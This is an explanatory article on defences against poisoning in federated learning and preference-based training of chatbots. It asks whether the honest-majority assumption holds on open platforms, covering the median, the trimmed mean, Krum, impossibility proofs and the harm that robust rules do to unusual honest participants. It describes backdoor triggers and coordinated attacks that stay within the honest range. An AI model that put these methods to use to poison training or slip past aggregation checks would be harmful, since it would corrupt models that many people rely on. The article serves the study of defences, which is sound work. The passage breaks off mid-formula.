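# The honest-majority assumption in defences against data poisoning, and whether it holds on open platforms

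## Poisoning, robust training and the assumption of an honest majority

Poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model during training by someone who supplies bad data, bad feedback or bad changes to the model itself. Many defences against it work only if more than half of the contributors are honest, which researchers call the honest-majority assumption. The assumption matters most for services that let almost anyone contribute, such as chatbots that learn from their users' ratings, or language models that strangers train together over the internet. Most users of a public service have no wish to sabotage it, but whether a model trained on their contributions is fairly safe also depends on how many accounts one person can control and how much damage a few attackers can do.

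### What poisoning looks like

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts any adversarial attack on a language model's training as poisoning, including attacks on later training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The simplest attacks change labels. In an example from *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), an attacker relabels spam emails as "non-spam" so that a filter trained on them lets spam through. Other attackers plant a trigger. In some early attacks on language models, the trigger was the meaningless string "cf". The poisoned model behaved normally until "cf" appeared in its input, then gave the answer the attacker had chosen.

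A trigger of this kind is a form of targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour only on chosen inputs or topics. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's quality in general. Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, and training then runs as usual. In training shared by many parties, model poisoning means that the attacker submits doctored changes to the model itself. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, regard model poisoning as the stronger attack, because the changes need not resemble any that real training would produce.

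### How models come to learn from strangers

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each participant keeps its own records, such as the photographs on a phone or a hospital's scans, and sends the organiser only the model changes computed from those records. This protects privacy, but Carney and colleagues point out that it also makes poisoning harder to detect, because the organiser never sees the data.

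Chatbots learn from preference feedback, meaning users' or raters' choices between answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like a given answer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. The raters may be paid staff, but feedback may also come from any member of the public who can click a button. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, its account of a faulty ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025, the update introduced an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar scheme that uses a heart emoji as the sign of approval.

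In crowd labelling, a simpler case, several people label the same item, such as a photo of a dog that could be a "husky" or a "beagle", and the organiser keeps the answer that most of them gave. Developers can also combine preference labels by majority vote. The usual reasoning, set out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), is that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so the noise averages out with enough labels.

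In an open training run, strangers contribute computing power, with or without data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a language model with 72 billion parameters that at least 70 participants trained over the internet, with no list of approved members. A validator scored the submissions in each round and chose which to include. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work per round and 16.9 had it included. Taking part was expensive, since the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

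*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, trained in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Here too the organisers kept some control. A gatekeeper service verified newcomers' software before admitting them, and contributors could work only on the model's middle layers, while the organisers ran the first and last stages.

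A participant, then, may be an account, a device, an organisation or a rater, depending on what the scheme counts as one contributor.

### One round of federated learning

All these schemes gather contributions from many sources and combine them. Federated learning shows the steps most clearly. A model is in essence a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them little by little. One round of the most common procedure, federated averaging, goes like this:

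1. The server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data, which shifts the parameters slightly.
3. Each participant sends its result back. The difference between the new parameters and the old ones is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, often giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the average to the model.

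The next round starts from the new model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving or the organiser calls a halt.

Averaging participants' updates leaves training vulnerable to a single attacker. Suppose ten participants with equal weight update one parameter, and nine of them send values close to +1 that add up to 9. If the tenth sends −109, the average is −10, so the model moves about ten times as far as the honest nine wanted, in the opposite direction. More generally, an attacker can make the average of n updates equal any value z by sending nz − S, where S is the sum of the other updates. An attacker who does not know S can still ruin the round by sending an extremely large value. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) cites an earlier proof that one such participant is enough to keep training from settling on a good model.

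The obvious remedy is to limit the size of updates. In their open run, Lidin and colleagues scaled contributions relative to the median size so that no participant could dominate with an abnormally large update. This does less against many updates of ordinary size that all push the model in the same direction.

Robust aggregation goes further and replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. One such rule is the median. In the example, the median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth of the ten numbers when sorted, and it stays near +1 whatever the tenth participant sends. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

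To use the trimmed mean, the server needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. Suppose it trims one value from each end, but two of the ten participants send −109. One bad value remains with seven honest ones, and the trimmed mean is about −12.8. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that underestimating the number of attackers can make the error of a robust rule arbitrarily large. Overestimating it is also harmful, because the best error a rule can guarantee gets worse as the number of attackers it must tolerate increases.

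### Byzantine participants and the one-half condition

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether out of malice or because of a fault. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle in distributed computing about commanders who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Analysts usually assume that Byzantine participants are very capable. Ergisi and colleagues assume that they know the server's rule and every honest update, and that they can plan a joint attack. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the server has no information about which participants are Byzantine or how many there are. The goal is to find the model that best fits the honest participants' data alone.

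If n is the number of participants and f the number of Byzantine ones, the honest-majority assumption is f < n/2. Recent papers state it in nearly the same form but differ in how far they justify it. Chen and colleagues adopt it because earlier work proved the problem intractable for any rule without it. Shome and Eiers give a more intuitive reason: their method identifies the pattern that most updates share, and a majority of attackers would decide that pattern. Carney and colleagues stipulate, without giving a reason, that malicious participants "do not hold a majority". They build this condition into their method, in which participants vote on each update and the system accepts only those that win more than 50% of the vote. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Guard*, assume that the malicious share "does not exceed half", also without giving a reason, and their wording allows exactly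 half of the participants to be malicious.

None of these reasons is a finding about real participants. The first two explain why a defence needs an honest majority, and the stipulations do not explain even that. The experiments also tend to use shares of malicious participants some way below the limit. Shome and Eiers made 9 of 25 participants malicious in their main comparison, and Ergisi and colleagues tested shares of 10%, 20% and 30%.

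The same threshold appears when participants report labels and nothing is averaged. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) analyses a payment scheme that rewards a participant for agreeing with a peer more often than chance would predict. Suppose there are two equally common labels, so chance agreement is 50%, and honest participants mislabel 10% of items. Two honest participants then agree 82% of the time, while an honest participant and one who deliberately flips every label agree only 18% of the time. If 30% of peers are flippers, an honest participant agrees with a random peer about 63% of the time (0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 18%) and earns a reward. If 50% are flippers, agreement falls to exactly 50% and the reward disappears, and with any more flippers honest reporting loses money.

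Maric and Abbas (2026) observe in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* that the guarantees concern the participants who are active in a given round, although people commonly apply the honest-majority condition to everyone who belongs to the system. The condition is that fewer than half of the participants whose inputs the server combines are Byzantine. A platform with a million well-meaning members could still violate it in a round with twenty participants if ten or more of those participants were Byzantine.

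### Honest and benign

An honest participant, in the technical sense, follows the training procedure and reports its real data or judgement. A benign user is a person with no wish to corrupt the model. Suppose a chatbot asks a user which of two answers is better, and she taps the left one without reading either, to dismiss the question. She is benign but not honest in this sense, because she has not reported a real judgement.

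In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people readily answer questions on which they hold no real opinion. When they filtered the most inconsistent raters out of preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that people with no hostile intent can swing a majority, and that this may be common. It does not show which verdict was right, and an inconsistent rater may have a real view that is merely unsettled.

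Participants can also count as honest in the technical sense without much goodwill. Han and colleagues' analysis includes "curious-but-honest" participants, who carry out every training step correctly but try to infer other people's private data from the updates.

The popular case for safety assumes benign users, who are not necessarily the honest participants that the mathematical guarantees assume. Those guarantees have no separate category for people who mean well but click at random. An analyst has to treat their careless clicks either as ordinary variation among honest contributions, which the defence must then tolerate, or as Byzantine inputs.

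### The argument from a well-meaning public

Getting from "most users mean well" to "the model is protected" takes several steps. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A rule exists that tolerates almost half. As long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, and whatever they send, the rule keeps the result close to what the honest participants would have produced by themselves.

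2. Honest participants are alike enough for the rule to work. Ergisi and colleagues note that robust methods often assume that honest updates resemble one another and that malicious ones stand out. For preference feedback, the standard model implicitly treats all raters as sharing one underlying set of preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of its statistics.

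3. One account is one participant. Each account or device stands for a separate person or organisation, and nobody mounts a Sybil attack, which means taking part under many identities at once.

4. Few participants are malicious. Sabotage appeals to hardly anyone, so attackers fall far short of half.

5. The inputs used mirror the population. If 2% of a platform's users are malicious, then roughly 2% of the ratings or updates that go into training are malicious too.

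6. A minority can do little harm. Whatever influence the rule leaves to attackers who make up less than half of the participants is too weak to matter.

If all six are true, a platform whose users mostly mean well will produce a model that the remaining few cannot seriously damage.

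## Why robust aggregation fails at one half

The first premise, that some rule tolerates almost half of the participants being malicious, is largely true, and a small example shows why. Of seven participants, four are honest and report 9, 10, 11 and 12, while three are malicious and each report 1,000. The mean is about 435, far from any honest report. The median, the fourth number in order of size, is 12. But if a fourth attacker replaces the participant who reported 12, the median becomes 1,000.

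The three attackers, though outnumbered, moved the median to 12, the highest of the four honest reports, which average 10.5. They could move it no higher, because the fourth-lowest of seven reports cannot exceed the largest of the four honest ones.

### The breakdown point

A rule's breakdown point is the malicious share at which attackers can make its error as large as they like. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the concept to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. The concept also applies to accidental errors, since a misplaced decimal point can distort an average as badly as a deliberately false value.

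The mean of seven reports has a breakdown point of one in seven, because a single extreme report can move it arbitrarily far. The median of seven reports has a breakdown point of four in seven. With an even number of reports, the median breaks down when exactly half are malicious. For example, honest reports of 9, 10 and 11 and three malicious reports of 1,000 have a median of 505.5, the midpoint between 11 and 1,000. The attackers can raise this median without limit by sending larger numbers.

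Loh's lecture slides *Robust statistics* (2023) state that no rule in a very broad class has a higher breakdown point than the median. The class contains every rule whose result shifts along with its inputs, so that adding 5 to each report adds 5 to the answer. Some restriction of this kind is needed because a rule that ignores the reports and always returns 10 never breaks down. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* makes this point with the example of a "stupid" constant.

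### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

A model update contains a value for every parameter, so a robust rule for training has to combine lists of numbers. The coordinate-wise median does this by taking the median of the values that participants sent for each parameter. If fewer than half of those values are malicious, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one lies at or above it, so the median stays within the range of honest values. This holds for each parameter separately, and the combined list may be one that no participant sent.

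The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. If f participants are Byzantine and the server trims f values from each end, n − 2f remain. A malicious value can survive only if it lies between two honest ones. The server has discarded f values larger than it, and at most f − 1 of those came from the other attackers, so at least one was honest. The same reasoning applies at the lower end. Once f reaches half of n, no values are left to average. In the example with three attackers among seven participants, only the 12 remains.

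*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple and fast, and as good performers when there are few parameters, although their accuracy does not depend on the number of parameters in the best possible way. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives how quickly their error shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose m participants hold k examples each and a share α of them is Byzantine. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the error of training with the trimmed mean is

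α/√k + 1/√(km).

If each participant has 100 examples and 20% of participants are malicious, the first term is 0.02. Increasing the number of participants from 100 to 10,000 cuts the second term from 0.01 to 0.001 but leaves the first unchanged. A platform therefore cannot reduce its attackers' effect by recruiting more users if the malicious share stays the same.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced Krum, which compares whole updates, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). They first considered picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two cooperating attackers can defeat that rule. Suppose five honest participants report 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, one attacker sends 1,000, and the other sends 175.8, which is about the average of the other six reports. The report nearest the overall average always has the smallest total squared distance,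 so the server picks 175.8. Another option was to examine every group of n − f updates and keep the most tightly packed one. This is more robust but impractically slow, because with 100 participants and 30 attackers there are about 3 × 10²⁵ groups to examine.

Krum combines the two ideas:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
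3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which means at least 2f + 3 participants. Step 2 relies on the honest majority. Of the n − f − 2 neighbours that count towards an update's score, at most f are malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the condition ensures that this number is at least one. An attacker's update can still be selected, but only if it is close to honest updates.

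The opening example shows why Krum needs more than a bare honest majority. With seven participants and f = 3, the server adds up each report's distances to its two nearest reports and picks the report with the lowest total. Each report of 1,000 matches two others and scores 0, whereas the best honest score is 2, so the server picks 1,000. Krum needs nine participants to tolerate three attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant that counts one more neighbour. The score for each report of 1,000 then includes its large distance to the 12, so the server picks 10 or 11 instead. The variant's guarantee holds for any malicious share below half.

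Krum's original guarantee also requires honest updates to be close to the ideal update, the one that perfect information would give. They differ from it because each participant computes its update from a limited sample of data. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, if 9 of 25 participants are malicious, the typical error of an honest update must be below about 4% of the ideal update's size. An honest majority does not ensure this, though participants can reduce the error by using more data for each update.

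### The label-swapping argument

A cleverer rule might be expected to survive a tie. None can, because of what the server is able to see.

Suppose a server receives reports from six participants, three of whom report 10 and three 1,000. The low group may be honest, with data for which 10 is the right answer, while the attackers in the high group behave exactly as honest participants would if the right answer were 1,000. Or the high group may be honest, while the attackers in the low group imitate participants for whom 10 is right. The server receives the same six messages in both cases, so a rule that uses only the messages must give the same answer in both. An answer of 10 or 1,000 is wrong by 990 in one of the cases, and an answer of 505 is wrong by 495 in both. The attackers could make these errors larger by reporting a value further from the honest one.

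Watching the participants over many rounds of training does not help, because the imitators can faithfully follow the training procedure on invented data throughout. The argument also applies when attackers outnumber honest participants. With three honest participants and four attackers, three of the attackers imitate a rival honest group, and the fourth sends the same message whichever group is honest.

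The swap fails with four honest participants and three attackers, because exchanging the labels would produce a case with four attackers, which the honest-majority assumption excludes. The server cannot observe which group is honest, so it relies on the assumption that the larger one is. The median stays within the range of the larger group's values, whether or not that group is honest.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) formalises this reasoning, and Chen and colleagues cite its result for the one-half condition. Each participant has a cost function, which measures how badly a model fits that participant's data, and the aim is to find the model with the lowest total cost for the honest participants. Liu and colleagues call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if, even when up to f of the n participants are Byzantine, its output always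 lies within a distance ε of the best model for every group of n − f honest participants. They prove that if f ≥ n/2, no deterministic algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient, however large ε is.

The proof uses two participants, one of them Byzantine. The honest participant's cost is lowest at some point, say 10. The Byzantine participant submits a copy of that cost function, shifted by slightly more than 2ε. If ε is 1, the copy might have its lowest point at 12.5. An acceptable answer must then lie between 9 and 11 if the first participant is honest, and between 11.5 and 13.5 if the second is. These ranges do not overlap, so no single answer is acceptable in both cases. A larger ε does not help, because the attacker can shift the copy further.

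### What a majority of attackers cannot be sure of

The result of Liu and colleagues means that no deterministic rule using only the participants' inputs can guarantee a bounded error against every attack, but a majority of attackers may still fail. Suppose three honest participants report 9, 10 and 11, two attackers send 1,000, and two others send −1,000. Four of the seven participants are malicious, yet the median is 10 because the attackers' values cancel each other out.

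The proof also does not cover rules that use chance. In the six-participant example, a server could choose between 10 and 1,000 by coin toss and be right half of the time, whichever group is honest. It cannot do better in both cases, because its chances of answering about 10 and about 1,000 cannot add up to more than 100%. A 50% chance of error is poor protection for a model that millions of people may use.

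Unlimited error also requires an unbounded range of answers. If participants rate a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5, a server that always records 3 is never wrong by more than 2. Always recording 3 is useless, but when half of the participants say 1 and the other half say 5, no deterministic rule can guarantee a smaller error.

Outside information is a much more promising way to get around the proof. The label swap works only if the server sees the same thing in both cases. A server with even a few examples it knew were genuine could test the answers 10 and 1,000 against them, which is how training with trusted data can work without an honest majority. Knowing which participants are honest would have the same effect. A platform that lets anyone register has neither kind of information unless the operator collects it.

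### How error grows below one half

Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires an honest majority, but they also prove that honest participants' data must be similar enough. Even when a guarantee holds, it weakens steadily as the share of malicious participants rises.

Loh gives the worst case for the median when honest values follow a bell curve. If a share ε of all values is malicious and the attackers place every one of them on the same side, they can shift the median by

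Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

standard deviations of the honest values, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into the point below which that share lies. A malicious share of 10% can shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations. At 30% the shift is 0.57, at 40% it is 0.97, and at 49% it is 2.06. An error of two standard deviations would place the result beyond about 98% of honest values, although the median has not yet broken down.

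A better rule would not remove this problem. Chen and colleagues report that with f attackers among n participants, even a rule set to the exact number of attackers cannot guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. For 100 participants, this factor is 0.125 with 10 attackers, 2 with 40 and 24.5 with 49. *Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound of 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) for its variant of Krum, which rises similarly, from 6.75 with 10 attackers to 153 with 49. These are worst cases, and many real attacks do less damage. But the honest-majority assumption is supposed to ensure a result close to what honest participants would have produced alone, and when the malicious share is just under half, no rule can guarantee that unless the honest updates are nearly identical.

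### Estimating the number of attackers

Krum, like the trimmed mean, depends on an estimate of f. On an open platform, a server cannot reliably estimate f by observing participants, because an attacker may behave honestly for a while. Liu and colleagues note that a server cannot in general tell whether there are exactly f Byzantine participants or fewer.

Chen and colleagues measured how misjudging the number of attackers affects accuracy. They trained an image classifier with 16 participants, of whom either none or four were Byzantine, and varied the number of attackers that the trimmed mean allowed for. The attack was crude: the Byzantine participants sent random numbers. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. Random guessing among the ten kinds of image would score 10%.

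| Attackers allowed for | None present, similar data | None present, very different data | Four present, similar data | Four present, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by just one greatly reduced accuracy. When the server allowed for three and faced four, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 25.7% if participants had similar data, and almost to chance if their data were very different. Overestimating by three lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points with similar data but about 11 points with very different data. Preparing for seven attackers when there were none lowered it by 2.4 points with similar data and 22 with very different data. An operator who is unsure of the number should therefore guess high,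 which will reduce accuracy only slightly if participants' data are similar.

The theory matches this pattern. Chen and colleagues prove that when the server's estimate f̂ of the number of attackers is at least as large as the true number f, the best guarantee is proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂), where n is the number of participants. With 16 participants and four attackers, this factor is 0.5 if the estimate is right and 1.4 if the server allows for seven.

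The median requires no estimate, but in effect it always allows for the largest possible minority of attackers. Trimming seven values from each end of a list of 16 leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. The bottom row of the table therefore also gives the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median, including its loss of 22 points when there were no attackers.

Recent defences differ on whether the server must be given the number of attackers. The method of Ergisi and colleagues requires this number, f, because the server scores every participant and then drops the f with the lowest scores. Shome and Eiers's method does not. The server compresses each update in the same way and records how the compression distorts it, then gives less weight to updates whose distortion is unlike that of the main group and takes a weighted median. The method still assumes an honest majority, even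 though Shome and Eiers tested it with data spread evenly among participants, where honest updates should look alike.

### Similar thresholds in other fields

Computer scientists use the language of honest majorities for several other problems, and a guarantee in one does not carry over to another.

Machines that must agree without a central server face a stricter limit. If they cannot sign their messages, more than two-thirds of them must be honest. Suppose there are three machines, and A tells B to attack, but C tells B that A's order was to retreat. B cannot determine whether A gave conflicting orders or C misreported A's order. It could if A signed its orders with a signature that C could not forge. Ordinary federated learning avoids this problem because every participant reports to one trusted server. Liu and colleagues note that an algorithm designed for such a server also works in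 a network without one, provided that f < n/3, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of participants. For 25 participants, the limit falls from 12 attackers to 8.

In cryptography, "honest majority" refers to the machines that carry out a joint computation. Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFL*, describe a system in which two servers add up participants' updates without either server seeing an individual update. Each submission involves three parties, the participant and the two servers, and an honest majority means that at most one of them is corrupt. The system also withstands a dishonest majority, in which a server colludes with participants, but this means that honest participants' data stay private and that nobody can falsify the sum undetected. It does not mean that a model survives when most participants send poisoned updates. Jiang and colleagues explain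 that the conventional definition of security does not cover whether inputs are valid, so the servers can add up poisoned updates correctly and still produce a poisoned sum. They therefore add a separate check that rejects oversized updates, but acknowledge that some attacks with hidden triggers get past checks of this type.

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, count resources instead of participants. Bitcoin depends on honest operators controlling most of the computing power. Other blockchains count stake, meaning coins that operators put up as a deposit, and often require honest operators to hold two-thirds of it. Opening a thousand accounts adds a thousand votes on a platform that counts each account as a participant, but it adds no computing power or coins on a blockchain. The majority's power over a blockchain is also narrower. It can decide which transactions enter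 the ledger and in what order, but it cannot spend another person's coins without that person's digital signature, which anyone can check. Training on public feedback has no equivalent check, because a server can verify which account sent a rating but not whether the rating was sincere.

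## How disagreement among honest users lowers the limit

When honest participants are much alike, which is the argument's second premise, attackers must make up half of all participants to defeat the best robust rules. On an open platform, honest participants often differ too much for this to hold, and a smaller group of attackers can then do the same damage.

In the earlier example, honest reports of 9, 10, 11 and 12 averaged 10.5, and three attackers could move the median only as far as 12. Suppose the honest reports are instead 0, 5, 10 and 27. They still average 10.5, but three attackers who send large numbers now move the median to 27. Three reports of 27 are enough to do this, and they look just like the honest report of 27, whereas a report of 1,000 would be conspicuous.

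A robust rule keeps its answer near most of the reports. If honest reports cluster tightly, any answer near them is good and a distant report is suspicious. But when honest reports are scattered, the area they cover contains many bad answers, and a distant report may well come from an honest participant with unusual data.

### Measuring disagreement

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far disagreement lowers the limit. Its proof, like that of Liu and colleagues, gives each participant a cost function. The function's gradient lists its slope for each model parameter, and a training step moves the model in the opposite direction. Participants have different gradients if training on their data would change the model in different ways.

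Honest participants satisfy what Allouah and colleagues call (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible model θ,

(1/h) Σ ‖gᵢ(θ) − ḡ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖ḡ(θ)‖².

Here h is the number of honest participants, gᵢ(θ) is the gradient of honest participant i, ḡ(θ) is the average of the honest gradients, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. The left side is the average squared distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. G² caps the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest participants as a whole, where their average gradient is zero. B² caps how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point.

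Most earlier analyses used G alone, which is the same as setting B to zero. Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even when two participants fit a straight line with one parameter, θ. The first participant's data point gives a slope of θ. The second's contains no information about θ, so its slope is zero. At θ = 10, the average slope is 5 and the average squared distance from it is 25. At θ = 100, the average squared distance is 2,500. It grows without limit as θ increases, so no fixed G² can bound it. But it always equals the square of the average slope, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1.

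### The limit and the minimum error

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error under this condition unless the malicious share f/n is below

1/(2 + B²).

Below that limit, the error that an algorithm can guarantee is still at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

The error is the amount by which the honest participants' average loss exceeds its minimum, and μ measures how sharply that average loss curves. If B is zero, the limit is the usual one-half. The table shows the effect of increasing B², and its last column gives the middle factor of the error formula for 20 attackers among 100 participants.

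| B² | Malicious share must be below | Most attackers among 100 | Error factor with 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 10% | 9 | no guarantee |

Existing rules may fail at a somewhat lower share of attackers than the limits in the table. Allouah and colleagues found that the best of these rules come within a constant factor of the minimum error but do not reach the limit. Attackers can also slow training under their guarantee. With 20 attackers among 100 participants and B² = 1, even an ideal rule might need one and a half times as many rounds. It is an open question whether this delay can be avoided.

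### Why indifferent participants do not help

The proof uses another label swap, this time with an honest majority. In a small version, Ada, Ben and Cleo are training a model with one parameter. Ada's data favour a value of 100 and Cleo's favour 0. Ben's data also favour 0, but so weakly that his loss function has only 1/2,500 of the curvature of Ada's or Cleo's. Either Ada or Cleo is Byzantine, and the server does not know which.

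If Cleo is the attacker, the best model for Ada and Ben is 99.96, because Ben has only a weak preference. If Ada is the attacker, the best model for Ben and Cleo is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any model it chooses is about 50 or more away from the best one in at least one case. The median does worse, because between 0 and 100 the middle slope of the three is always Ben's. Training therefore drifts slowly towards 0, which is almost 100 away from the best model if Cleo is the attacker.

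Two of the three participants are honest, but Ben's data provide too little information to show which of the other two is honest. The example satisfies the condition with G² = 1 and B² = 1, for which the limit is exactly one in three. If Ada's value is 1,000 and Ben's cost curves only 1/250,000 as sharply as hers, G² and B² stay the same and the error grows tenfold. Repeating this change makes the error arbitrarily large.

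### How much do honest participants disagree?

For a common class of problems, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the sharpest curvature of any honest participant's cost. If L is five times μ, B² is 9 and the limit is about 9%. This formula can overestimate B² and so understate the limit. When all the participants' costs curve equally, it gives B² = 1, but the true value is zero because their disagreement does not grow.

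In their main experiment, an extreme case, ten honest participants each held images of only one handwritten digit, and between one and nine attackers reversed the direction of their updates. The team tried the trimmed mean, Krum and two kinds of median, each after a step that mixed every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the participants (here, four of 14), well below one-half, though the experiment tested only one attack on a simple model. Very different data do not always lead to failure. In another test, with seven honest participants holding one data point each and three attackers, training succeeded against all four attacks tried.

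More recent papers measure disagreement this way. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) does so because the older condition fails for line fitting. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates the limit and traces the difficulty to honest participants with unusual loss functions, whom no server can tell from attackers.

The most important qualification comes from *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Two of these researchers also worked on the 2023 theorem. They studied regression, the task of predicting a number, and derived G and B from the participants' data instead of assuming them. In their setting, B² shrinks in proportion to the number of examples each participant uses per round, so with enough data the limit returns to one-half.

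This does not contradict the theorem, because Toso and colleagues assume that honest participants' inputs vary equally in every direction, which gives all their cost functions the same underlying curvature, whereas the impossibility proof relies on cost functions that curve very differently. Toso and colleagues also assume fresh examples in every round, but a real participant often reuses the same ones. More data reduces only the disagreement that comes from small samples. If honest participants' data follow different underlying patterns, that difference remains in G² however much data there is, and attackers can exploit it.

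An operator cannot easily determine the limit for its own platform, because the limit depends on B, and measuring B requires knowing which participants are honest. Even with that knowledge, Allouah and colleagues could only estimate B by checking a series of models along one line.

### Honest participants who lose their influence

A low limit matters only if there are attackers, but robust rules can harm unusual honest participants even when there are no attackers. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Every participant was honest, but the server was set to defend against one attacker.

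In the heart-disease data, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients sent the most unusual updates, and the robust rules that counted hospitals equally gave it only 49% to 66% of an equal share of influence. Small size was not the cause, because the most unusual centre in a set of skin images also lost influence, and it was the largest. It had 53% of the training data, and the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share. Accuracy, averaged over the types of skin lesion, fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum.

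The harm varies between rules. Centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on two of the three datasets and raised it on the third. On the heart data, the median was also more accurate than plain averaging, and even the worst-served hospital gained about three points. Losing influence therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but losing all of it can reduce accuracy sharply. Malkani found that a model trained without one hospital's data could be up to 34 points less accurate on that hospital's heart patients.

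Disagreement among honest users also makes attackers harder to detect. In one of Malkani's tests, a malicious hospital sent values one standard deviation from the honest average, well within the normal range. On the heart data, this lowered the worst-served hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points when the values were combined by taking the median, but by only 0.3 when they were simply averaged. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that are similarly hard to notice because they keep a model's overall accuracy normal while making it unfair to some groups.

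In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often defences reject honest participants. They studied a training scheme that enlarges the updates of participants whom the current model serves badly, so that the model learns more from them. A defence that filters out large updates rejected 22% to 36% of the honest submissions from the worst-served fifth, averaged over seven attacks. Under the single worst attack, it rejected up to 92%. Other schemes do not enlarge updates in this way, so these figures do not apply directly to them.

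Their own method, which compares updates with a few trusted examples, rejected under 10% on average but 68% in its worst case. The team also set the server to reject up to four submissions, then reduced the number of attackers from four to none. Accuracy barely changed, but the server rejected honest participants' submissions in place of the attackers'. At worst, badly served participants kept 61% of their influence, down from 84%.

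Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, give a further reason why operators may overestimate the number of attackers. A server that picks participants at random each round must allow for rounds that happen to include unusually many attackers, so it has to discard even more updates. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues warn that some people with rare data might then never contribute to the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also lists being mistaken for an adversary among the harms these participants face.

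### When raters want different things

People who rate a chatbot's answers may disagree about what a good answer is, whereas two hospitals with different patients may at least agree on what a correct diagnosis is. Collecting more data won't resolve the raters' disagreement.

Suppose 100 honest people score a long, detailed answer from 1 to 5. Sixty of them want short answers and give it 1, while forty like detail and give it 5. The mean is 2.6 and the median is 1. A developer who switches from the mean to the median as a precaution has removed the influence of forty honest people, even though nobody has attacked. A trimmed mean reduces their influence gradually. Trimming 20 scores from each end gives 2.33, trimming 30 gives 2, and trimming 40 gives 1.

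The theorem of Allouah and colleagues does not apply directly to votes, but a divided vote is also easier to overturn. If a share p of honest voters prefers the winning answer, attackers can reverse the result once they exceed

(2p − 1)/(2p)

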